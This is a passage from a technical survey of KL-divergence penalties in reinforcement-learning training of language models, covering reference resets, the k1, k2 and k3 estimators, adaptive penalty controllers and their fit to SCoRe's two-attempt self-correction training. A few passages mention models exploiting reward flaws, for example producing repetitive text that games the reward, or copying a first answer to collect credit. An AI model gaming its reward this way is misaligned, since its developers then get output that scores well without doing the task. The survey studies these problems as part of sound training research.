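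A fixed reference restricts the policy more as training continues. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since revised, ordinary training with a checker stalls after a few hundred updates because the accumulated divergence from the reference comes to dominate the objective. ProRL, a 2025 method for long training runs, keeps the penalty but periodically replaces the reference with a recent copy of the policy. Each time, it also resets the optimiser's running averages of past gradients.

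The formula for the best policy shows what such resets do. With a fixed reference, the ideal policy multiplies the base model's probabilities by exp(r/β). If training reaches that policy and it becomes the new reference, the next round multiplies by the same factor again. After k rounds,

$$\pi_k(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{k\,r(x,y)/\beta},$$

where π₀ is the original base model. This is the ideal policy for a fixed reference and a weight of β/k. For a base model that is right half the time and a weight of 1, accuracy rises to 73% after one round, 88% after two and 95% after three. The penalty still limits the change within each round, but its hold on the original model weakens with every reset.

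Resets therefore suit a designer who wants stable steps and does not mind where the policy ends up. Zhang and colleagues also update the reference periodically for that reason. *ARMOR* reports higher accuracy when the reference moves every 80, 120 or 160 updates than when it stays fixed, although its reference supplies examples, not a penalty. Resets don't protect skills that only the original model had, and a reset after accuracy has begun to fall can make a bad policy the new reference.

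### Estimating the divergence from samples

The dispute is harder to settle because two programs with the same penalty weight may apply very different penalties. Three formulas, known as k1, k2 and k3, estimate the divergence from sampled tokens. With δ = log(π_θ/π_ref) for the sampled token, *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) gives them as

$$k_1=\delta, \qquad k_2=\tfrac12\delta^2, \qquad k_3=e^{-\delta}-1+\delta.$$

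OpenAI used the estimator k1, the plain log-ratio, for InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model, while GRPO uses k3. In the earlier example of a 90/10 policy and a 50/50 base model, k1 and k3 both average the true divergence of 0.37 nats, while k2 averages 0.28. Unlike k1, k3 is never negative, and it is less noisy than k1 when the two policies are close.

By this standard k2 looks like the worst choice. But training uses the gradient of the penalty, and an estimator with the right average can have the wrong gradient. When the weights change, they change both the estimate for each sampled answer and how often the policy samples that answer. For any estimator k, the full gradient is

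$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[k] = \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta k\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[k\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y)\big].$$

Adding the estimate to the loss and differentiating it computes only the first term, while subtracting the estimate from the reward as a plain number computes only the second. In *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, Tang and Munos (2025) found the first mistake in several open-source projects and papers.

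The next table shows the resulting pull towards the base model in the 90/10 example, measured as the gradient with respect to the log-odds of the favoured answer. The correct value is 0.20. The last column gives what Shah and colleagues observed when they trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on MATH problems with fresh samples.

| Estimator and where it enters | Pull in the example | Training in Shah and colleagues |
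|---|---|---|
| k1 in the reward | 0.20 | Stable |
| k1 in the loss | 0 | Unstable at some weights |
| k2 in the loss | 0.20 | Not tested |
| k3 in the loss (GRPO) | 0.40 | Stable |
| k3 in the reward | −0.20 | Partial or complete collapse |

The penalty adds only noise when k1 is used in the loss, and it pushes the policy away from the base model when k3 is used in the reward. In the second case, the rare answer receives a penalty of 2.39 and the common one 0.14, so training makes the rare answer even rarer, although the policy would need to produce it more often to return to the base model.

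With k3 in the loss, the model is pulled as it would be by forward KL at each token, not reverse KL. In the example, this pull is twice as strong. The difference matters because Shah and colleagues' main recommendation, to put k1 in the reward, rests on its giving better models than k3 in the loss at the same weight. At a weight of 0.05, Qwen scored 64.0% on MATH500 with k1 in the reward and 61.3% with k3 in the loss. On college biology, which was not part of the training, it scored 64.7% and 52.5%.

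But smaller weights also gave better results, so some of this advantage may come from a weaker effective penalty. Comparing k1 at a weight of 0.1 with k3 at 0.05 would be fairer, because the two penalties are about equally strong in the example.

| Qwen2.5-7B | MATH500 | College physics | College chemistry | College biology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k1 in the reward, weight 0.05 | 64.0% | 50.8% | 43.1% | 64.7% |
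| k1 in the reward, weight 0.1 | 61.4% | 41.9% | 35.3% | 51.7% |
| k3 in the loss, weight 0.05 | 61.3% | 42.9% | 37.3% | 52.5% |

The second and third rows are nearly identical. In the same comparison on Llama, k1 scores 4.3 points higher on MATH500 and k3 scores 3.6 points higher on chemistry. The factor of two is specific to the example and will vary in real models, but the near-tie suggests that Shah and colleagues partly measured the strength of the penalty. Their evidence against k1 in the loss and k3 in the reward does not have this weakness, because those settings made training unstable.

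Large training runs have begun to use a corrected formula. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) multiplies k3 by the ratio of the token's current probability to its probability at sampling time. Differentiating this product supplies the missing term, and the e^(−δ) parts cancel, so the strength of the pull toward the reference equals the log-ratio. Without the correction, a token with a probability of 0.1% under the policy and 50% under the reference gets a weight of about 500, so a few rare tokens can dominate an update. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) avoids the same exponential by using k2. In its Sudoku experiments with a diffusion model, which fills in text over several passes instead of writing from left to right, k2 reached the highest reward of the three estimators.

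These results complicate *ARMOR*'s diagnosis. Its main experiments put k3 in the loss, so on average the penalty already had a forward-KL gradient at each token, and accuracy still fell. The same happened with k2, which follows reverse KL, so the direction of the divergence can't fully explain the drop. The problem may be that both penalties act only on text that the trained policy writes. Once the policy rarely starts a certain method, few samples contain it, and either penalty has little opportunity to restore it.

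### What carries over to two attempts

Except for the agent runs that Lambert describes, all these findings come from training on single answers. They are most relevant to SCoRe's general penalty weight of 0.01, which only lightly limits change in the second attempt. A reliable checker and the need for large improvements are good reasons to keep that weight small or set it to zero.

The first-attempt penalty has a different purpose. It is meant to stop the model from earning its reward through better first answers before it has learned to revise. Even with a perfect checker, the model earns full marks by copying a right first answer into its second attempt. SCoRe's Stage I is therefore meant to postpone improvement in the first attempt, which DAPO is designed to leave unrestricted.

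On-policy training's natural closeness to the base model cannot replace this penalty either. Under the assumptions of Shenfeld and colleagues' theorem, training on the second answer's reward leads to a policy that produces the base model's successful transcripts in their original proportions. In the earlier example with rates close to Gemini's, 87.5% of those transcripts begin with a right answer, so the successful policy nearest to the base model rarely needs to revise its first answer.

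Reverse KL is also limited here, because if half of the base model's first answers are wrong, a policy that drops every wrong one incurs a divergence of only 0.69 nats. At SCoRe's combined weight of 0.11, that lowers the score by 0.08, the same reduction that an 8-point drop in second-attempt accuracy would cause. Forward KL would grow without limit and so would do more to keep the old mistakes available for practice. *ARMOR*'s remedy would also need to change, since it adds only correct reference answers and practice at repair requires wrong ones. Kumar and colleagues came closer to what is needed by using the base model's first answers as extra prompts.

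Moving the reference could defeat the purpose of the first-attempt penalty, because each reset makes the drifted model the new reference and so allows further drift. SCoRe's three-attempt version replaces the reference once, but only after the model has learned to revise on its second attempt.

The same arithmetic applies to the estimators here, so two repeats of SCoRe with identical KL penalty weights can constrain the first attempt to very different degrees if they use different estimators.

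## Penalty weights that adjust during training, from 2017 to 2026

Setting a target for the divergence, instead of a weight, avoids much of this mismatch between estimators. A controller measures the divergence during training, raises the weight when the divergence is above the target, and lowers the weight when the divergence is below it. If one estimator's penalty is twice as strong as another's, the controller settles on about half the weight. This works only if the penalty reduces the divergence. With k3 in the reward it does not, so a higher weight could increase the divergence, which would lead the controller to raise the weight again.

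### Aiming for a set divergence

Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, tested a controller of this kind as an alternative to the clipping that PPO normally uses to limit each update. They argued that one fixed weight rarely suits different problems, or even different stages of the same problem. With d for the measured divergence and d* for the target, their rule is

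$$\beta \leftarrow \begin{cases} 2\beta & \text{if } d > 1.5\,d^{*},\\ \beta/2 & \text{if } d < d^{*}/1.5,\\ \beta & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Suppose the target is 6 nats, the measured divergence is 10 and the weight is 0.2. The divergence is above the band around the target, which runs from 4 to 9 nats, so the weight doubles to 0.4 for the next update. Schulman and colleagues chose the constants 1.5 and 2 by rule of thumb and found the algorithm was not very sensitive to them.

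They compared the options on seven simulated robotics tasks, running each setting three times on each task. They scaled the scores so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result on each task gets 1.

| Limit on each update | Settings tried | Average scores |
|---|---|---|
| Clipping | Three clipping ranges | 0.70 to 0.82 |
| Adaptive KL weight | Targets from 0.003 to 0.03 | 0.68 to 0.74 |
| Fixed KL weight | Weights from 0.3 to 10 | 0.62 to 0.72 |
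| None | – | −0.39 |

The best adaptive setting beat the best fixed weight by only 0.02, and both did worse than the best clipping range. The controller also still needs tuning, since someone has to choose the target.

Ziegler and colleagues had a different reason for adjusting the weight. Their runs with the same weight but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different divergences, which made the results hard to compare. Their controller makes small corrections in proportion to the error:

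$$e = \mathrm{clip}\!\left(\frac{d - d^{*}}{d^{*}},\, -0.2,\, 0.2\right), \qquad \beta \leftarrow \beta\,(1 + 0.1\,e).$$

In the same example, the relative error is (10 − 6)/6, or 0.67, which the clip reduces to 0.2. The weight therefore rises by 2%, from 0.2 to 0.204. A measurement of 100 nats would produce the same increase, so one unusual batch can't change the weight much. Doubling the weight takes at least 35 updates, whereas PPO's rule can double it in one. This is slow but workable in a run of 2 million samples, or about 1,950 batches at the size used for the style tasks.

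The two controllers also use different measures of divergence. PPO's rule uses the divergence from the policy just before the update, averaged over the older policy's actions, while Ziegler and colleagues use reverse KL from the base model. Limiting each update does not limit the total drift. For example, if a policy picks a number from a bell curve of fixed width and each update shifts the curve by 0.01 nats in the same direction, the policy is 100 nats from where it started after 100 updates, because the divergence grows with the square of the distance. SCoRe needs the base model as its reference because its first-attempt penalty has to limit this accumulated drift.

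### What happened when others used a target

PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, now provides a ready-made version of Ziegler's rule called *AdaptiveKLController*. It takes a starting weight, a target divergence and a setting for how quickly the weight changes. According to its documentation, the weight falls when the divergence is below the target and rises when it is above.

This kind of controller can react too late. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* (2023), PPO with an adaptive weight starting at 0.05 gained reward at first, then lost some of it midway through training. The paper attributes the drop to a large deviation from the original policy, which made the penalty outweigh the reward. Ziegler's rule is prone to this because the weight keeps rising while the divergence exceeds the target. By the time the divergence falls back to the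 target, the weight may be much larger than necessary. Without KL control, PPO reached a higher reward at a much larger divergence.

Setting a KL target does not guarantee the outcome either. *Dynamic Multi-Reward Weighting for Multi-Style Controllable Generation* (2024) used adaptive control to train models to write in several styles at once. The researchers still had to search for a starting KL weight between 0.2 and 0.4 and discard runs that ended with a KL above 20 nats, which tended to produce repetitive text that exploited the reward.

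A more elaborate controller did better in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026). The paper used a PID controller, a standard engineering design that responds to the current error, its accumulated past and its rate of change. The researchers smoothed the noisy measurements, started the weight at 0.05 and did not let it fall below that value. In a typical run with the 70-billion-parameter Llama, the divergence stayed close to its target of 0.15. This does not show that the controller produced a better model than a good fixed weight would have.

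For SCoRe's first attempt, the minimum weight matters more than the rest of the design. A target controller lowers the penalty weight when drift is below the target. At the start of Stage I the trained model and the base model are identical, so PPO's rule would halve the weight after every update until the first answers had moved. Ten such updates would reduce it about a thousandfold. Because SCoRe is meant to keep first-attempt drift as small as possible, a rule that only ever raises the weight above a fixed minimum would suit it better.

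The target is also hard to choose because the divergence measures changes in both wording and correctness. In the earlier examples, a harmless change of wording added 3 nats, while eliminating every wrong answer added only 0.69 nats. Raising first-attempt accuracy from 50% to 72% can take as little as 0.1 nats. A target high enough to allow the change in wording would therefore also allow the model to stop making mistakes on its first attempts.

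### One sentence about SCoRe's first-attempt weight

In one sentence of their preprint, Kumar and colleagues mention a different kind of adjustment, an adaptive β₂ that "attempts to balance the magnitudes" of the first-attempt penalty and the second-attempt policy objective. They give no formula and report no test of it, and the settings they list for both main runs are fixed. The versions below are therefore reconstructions of what the sentence could mean.

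The most literal reading makes the two terms equal in size. With J₂ for the second attempt's expected reward, this gives

$$\beta_2 = \frac{J_2}{\mathrm{KL}_1}.$$

If J₂ is 0.5, the weight is 0.25 when the first attempt has drifted by 2 nats and 0.1 when it has drifted by 5. The weight falls as the drift grows, whereas a target controller would raise it. The total penalty stays at 0.5 however far the first attempt drifts.

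Another reading balances the sizes of the two gradients, which determine how strongly each term changes the weights of the network:

$$\beta_2 = \frac{\lVert \nabla_\theta J_2 \rVert}{\lVert \nabla_\theta \mathrm{KL}_1 \rVert}.$$

Close to the base model, the KL divergence grows with the square of the distance from it, but its gradient grows only in proportion to the distance. When the divergence rises from 2 nats to 5, a factor of 2.5, its gradient therefore grows by a factor of only about 1.6. If the reward's gradient stays the same, this weight falls more gently. The table compares the rules, with each weight starting at 0.25 and the controllers' target set to 2 nats.

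| Rule | Weight at 2 nats | Weight after drift reaches 5 nats | Penalty at 5 nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed weight | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.25 |
| Equal sizes | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Equal gradients | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.79 |
| PPO's controller, one update | 0.25 | 0.50 | 2.50 |
| Ziegler's controller, one update | 0.25 | 0.255 | 1.28 |

Both balancing rules divide by zero at the start of training, when the first attempt has not yet drifted, so a working version would need an upper limit on the weight. The penalty would then be strongest early in training, when a target controller would be lowering the weight. This would suit SCoRe, because leakage from the second attempt is probably greatest then.

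After that, the equal-sizes rule raises the weight as the second attempt earns more reward, while the equal-gradients rule lowers it as the second attempt approaches perfect accuracy, because little of the reward's gradient remains. Lowering the weight fits SCoRe's purpose better, since there is less leakage to counteract by then.

The earlier two-parameter model, in which s affects both attempts and u affects only the second, shows how strong gradient balancing could be. When the second attempt is right half the time, the reward's gradient is 0.25 in each parameter, which gives it a length of about 0.35. The penalty acts only on s, so a balanced penalty pushes s back with the full 0.35. This outweighs the reward's 0.25 and returns the first attempt to the base model. With SCoRe's fixed weight, the penalty's gradient at s = 1 is only 0.02. The result would be less clear in a real network,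 where parameters don't divide so cleanly and noise would inflate both gradient measurements.

A third possibility is that the "policy objective" is the quantity that training software differentiates, in which each answer's log-probability is multiplied by how far its reward exceeds the average reward of the other answers. That quantity can be negative or close to zero while the model learns well, so it would be a poor guide to the size of the penalty.

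The choice between the readings could have mattered when Cho and colleagues repeated SCoRe and the first-attempt divergence exploded. They used fixed weights, so their runs don't test any of these rules. A target controller would have responded by raising the weight, while the equal-sizes rule would have lowered it towards zero, the setting at which their training was stable. If the penalty itself caused the instability, a target controller would probably have made it worse.

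### A rule that runs in reverse

Zheng, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold-Aware Exploration for Reinforcement Learning in Video Generation*, trained the video model HunyuanVideo 1.5 with SAGE-GRPO, a method they introduced that lowers the penalty weight when the divergence is too large. The weight rises steadily from 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁵ over the first 100 updates. After that, SAGE-GRPO multiplies the weight by 0.9 if the average of the last ten divergence measurements is more than 1.5 times a target, and by 1.1 if the average is less than half the target.

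With a target divergence of 6 and an average of 10, the formula would lower the weight from 0.2 to 0.18. Zheng and colleagues describe the same direction in the text, where they say that a large divergence calls for a looser constraint. But relaxing the penalty when the divergence is already too high works against their stated aim of keeping it near the target. The printed loss also has a minus sign in front of the penalty, so minimising it as written would reward divergence. The rule they ran may differ from the printed one.

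Their results provide little evidence for or against the feedback rule. They compared a fixed weight of 10⁻⁵ with two rising schedules, and the rise from 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁵ did best. This supports starting with a weak penalty but does not test that rule. In the study where people compared videos, every model had trained for 100 iterations. If an iteration is one update, the feedback rule had not yet begun to act. The weight also starts the feedback phase at its upper limit, so at first it can only fall.

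SAGE-GRPO combines the two kinds of reference. One penalty measures divergence from the previous policy, as in PPO, and the other measures it from a copy that is refreshed at intervals during training. Zheng and colleagues compare them to controls on speed and position. Whether the penalties helped depended on how the parts of the reward were weighted. With equal weights for visual quality, motion and agreement with the prompt, training with both penalties scored 0.22 overall, against 0.49 with no penalty. With the weights for quality and motion halved, it scored 0.81, against −0.12 with no penalty.

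### Weights that depend on the reward

Target controllers apply one weight to a whole batch. A weight can also vary from sample to sample, as it does in ADRPO, a method introduced by Fan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Divergence Regularized Policy Optimization for Fine-tuning Generative Models*. The rule is

$$\beta = \beta_0 - A,$$

where A, the advantage, measures how much better a sample scored than the others for the same prompt. Good samples thus carry a smaller penalty and bad ones a larger one. For language models, Fan and colleagues set β₀ to 0.04 and limited A to the range from −0.04 to 0.04, so the weight stays between 0 and 0.08.

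In practice, the rule gives nearly every answer either the lowest or the highest penalty weight. GRPO normally rescales advantages to a standard deviation of 1, which puts nearly all of them far outside the clipping range. For example, if two of eight answers are right, their advantages are about 1.7 and those of the six wrong answers are about −0.6. After clipping, the right answers get a penalty weight of 0 and the wrong ones get 0.08.

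The clearest test used Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, a model that also takes audio as input, on questions about sounds, music and speech. ADRPO reached 76.0%, compared with 74.2% for GRPO with a fixed weight of 0.04 and 68.6% before training. The percentages are consistent with a test of 1,000 questions, in which case the lead over GRPO would be 18 questions, and some of it could be luck. Accuracy hardly changed when the weight's permitted range was halved (76.1%) or doubled (75.7%), even though the doubled range lets the weight drop to −0.04, which rewards the best samples for moving away from the base model.

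Fan and colleagues also trained two text models with about half a billion parameters each, using a learned reward model. The Qwen3 model's final reward was five times as high with ADRPO as with GRPO, but reward-model scores have no natural zero, so the ratio means little. Fan and colleagues did not compare ADRPO with smaller fixed weights, a serious omission because smaller weights often raise accuracy in training on single answers. Their main experiments were on images, where they penalised a different distance, Wasserstein-2, and the weight ranged from 0 to 2.

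*Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a paper on image generation, varies the weight in the opposite direction. It multiplies a baseline weight by each sample's raw reward, which is between 0 and 1. Low-reward images therefore get a weak penalty, which leaves room for large corrections, while high-reward images get a strong one, which makes it harder to exploit flaws in the reward model.

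Zhu and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium in this way. Their learning curves show that the reward rose faster than with a fixed weight, with little loss of image quality, but they do not quantify the gain. Part of it probably comes from a weaker penalty overall, because samples with an average reward of 0.6 have an average weight of only 0.6 times the baseline, and their comparison of fixed weights found that smaller ones sped up training. A fairer comparison would have used a fixed weight with the same average.

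A calculation suggests that ADRPO could suit SCoRe's first attempt, even though it removes the penalty from the right answers, whose share SCoRe is trying to hold down. In the example where training has moved a policy from 50/50 to 90/10 in favour of the right answer, with k3 in the loss as in GRPO, a weight of 1 gives a pull of 0.40 back towards the base model. Of this, 0.36 comes from the wrong answers, which the policy now rarely produces. Weights of 0 for right answers and 2 for wrong ones raise the pull to 0.72. Weights equal to the reward cut it to 0.04.

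The reason is that a penalty estimated from samples works mainly by making neglected answers more probable again. In Zhu and colleagues' image experiments, the penalty compares the two models' predictions directly for each sample, so this reversal does not apply to their results. A rule's effect on images is therefore a poor guide to its effect on a language model's first answers.

### Weights in preference training

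Two more schemes come from direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on recorded pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer. DPO also has a parameter β that sets the strength of the KL penalty in the underlying theory. Its loss for one pair is

$$-\log \sigma(\beta m),$$

where σ is the logistic function and m is the number of nats by which training has raised the preferred answer's log-probability relative to the rejected one's, compared with the reference model.

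*Adaptive KL Control for Direct Preference Optimization in Instruction-Following LLMs* (Chai, 2026) adjusts β with two loops. The fast loop temporarily raises β on batches where the model is uncertain which answer is better. The slow loop uses a smoothed KL divergence to limit drift. Chai reports consistent improvements on preference alignment tests over fixed, scheduled and other adaptive values of β.

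Chai links a high β to excessive drift, whereas in reinforcement learning a high β limits drift. Both can be true under the formula. At the start, m is zero and the gradient is proportional to β, so raising β from 0.1 to 0.5 makes the initial gradient five times larger. But the model reaches 90% confidence in the preferred answer when βm is 2.2, which requires an m of 22 nats at β = 0.1 and only 4.4 at β = 0.5. A higher β therefore makes the model move faster early on but reduces how far it has to move in total. For this reason, the fast loop can't be used to decide when SCoRe should raise its penalty.

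*KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) sets β separately for each pair. The method combines the outputs of the current model and the reference model to estimate how a model trained with a slightly different β would rate the two answers. DPO already computes both sets of outputs, so the estimate needs no extra runs of either model. Both this method and Chai's DualLoop-DPO learn from fixed pairs, so neither has to deal with first answers that change during training.

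### Relaxing the penalty on uncertain tokens

The penalty can also vary within an answer. Vassoyan, Beau and Plaud (2025), in *Ignore the KL Penalty!*, argue that a few tokens decide whether an answer is right, and that the base model is often unsure about exactly those tokens. They multiply each token's penalty by

$$C^{k}, \qquad C = 1 - \frac{H}{H_{\max}},$$

where H is the entropy of the base model's next-token probabilities and H_max is its largest possible value. C is 1 when the base model is certain and 0 when it finds all tokens equally likely.

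They tested this on addition with an 85-million-parameter version of GPT-2. The model first learned to add numbers of up to seven digits, writing out each step, and then practised on eight-digit numbers with reinforcement learning. Its typical mistake was to leave out a digit when copying a number, as if the number were a familiar length, and one such omission made the final answer wrong.

With the exponent k at 150, a token with a C of 0.999 keeps 86% of its penalty, and a token with a C of 0.99 keeps 22%. At 0.87, roughly the level of the decisive tokens in the seven-digit model, less than a billionth of the penalty remains. Such a large exponent makes sense only because the base model was almost certain about all the other tokens. A language model writing ordinary prose is unsure about many harmless choices of wording, so the same exponent would remove most of the penalty.

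Vassoyan and colleagues describe the improvement over the standard penalty as significant, but they are more cautious in their appendix. Averaged over nine runs, the method did slightly better for exponents from 10 to 500, with wide margins of error, and performance dropped sharply at 10,000. They show the gain in learning curves and do not give a final accuracy for each method.

This rule would suit SCoRe's first attempt poorly, because it would let the model correct the tokens that make its first answers wrong while still penalising changes elsewhere. Reversing the rule, with a heavier penalty on uncertain tokens, might preserve the mistakes while restricting the rest of the wording less. That would work only where uncertainty marks the decisive tokens, as it did in the addition task, and none of these experiments tested the reversed rule.

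### No adaptive weight for each attempt or turn

No published method appears to adapt a separate KL weight for each attempt or turn, though several multi-turn methods adjust other quantities by turn. *VAGEN* (2025), which trains agents that work from images, estimates how much each turn contributed to success and then divides that credit among the turn's tokens, but keeps the same KL weight throughout.

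*Stabilizing Off-Policy Training for Long-Horizon LLM Agent* (2025) comes closer. For each turn, its method averages the ratios between the current policy's token probabilities and those of the older policy that wrote the transcript, then uses that average to determine whether to clip the turn's update. This limits change within a turn. But like PPO's controller, the method measures change from a recent policy, so first answers could still drift gradually from the base model.

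Fixed weights have not always helped multi-turn training either. *Kevin* (2025) trained a model to write and refine programs for graphics processors over four turns. When the model began to produce nonsensical and repetitive text, the researchers tried a KL weight of 0.001 on the whole exchange. The reward levelled off with the penalty but kept rising without it. They instead dealt with the instability by strictly limiting the size of the gradient.

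A single controller for the whole exchange would not solve SCoRe's problem, because it would measure only the sum of the two attempts' divergences. With a target of 6 nats, it would treat a model whose first answers have moved by 5 nats and revisions by 1 the same as a model with those figures reversed. The first model has probably stopped making many of the mistakes it needs to practise correcting, while the second has mostly changed how it revises. Training software already computes the log-ratio of every token, so separate controllers would only require summing those ratios separately for each attempt.
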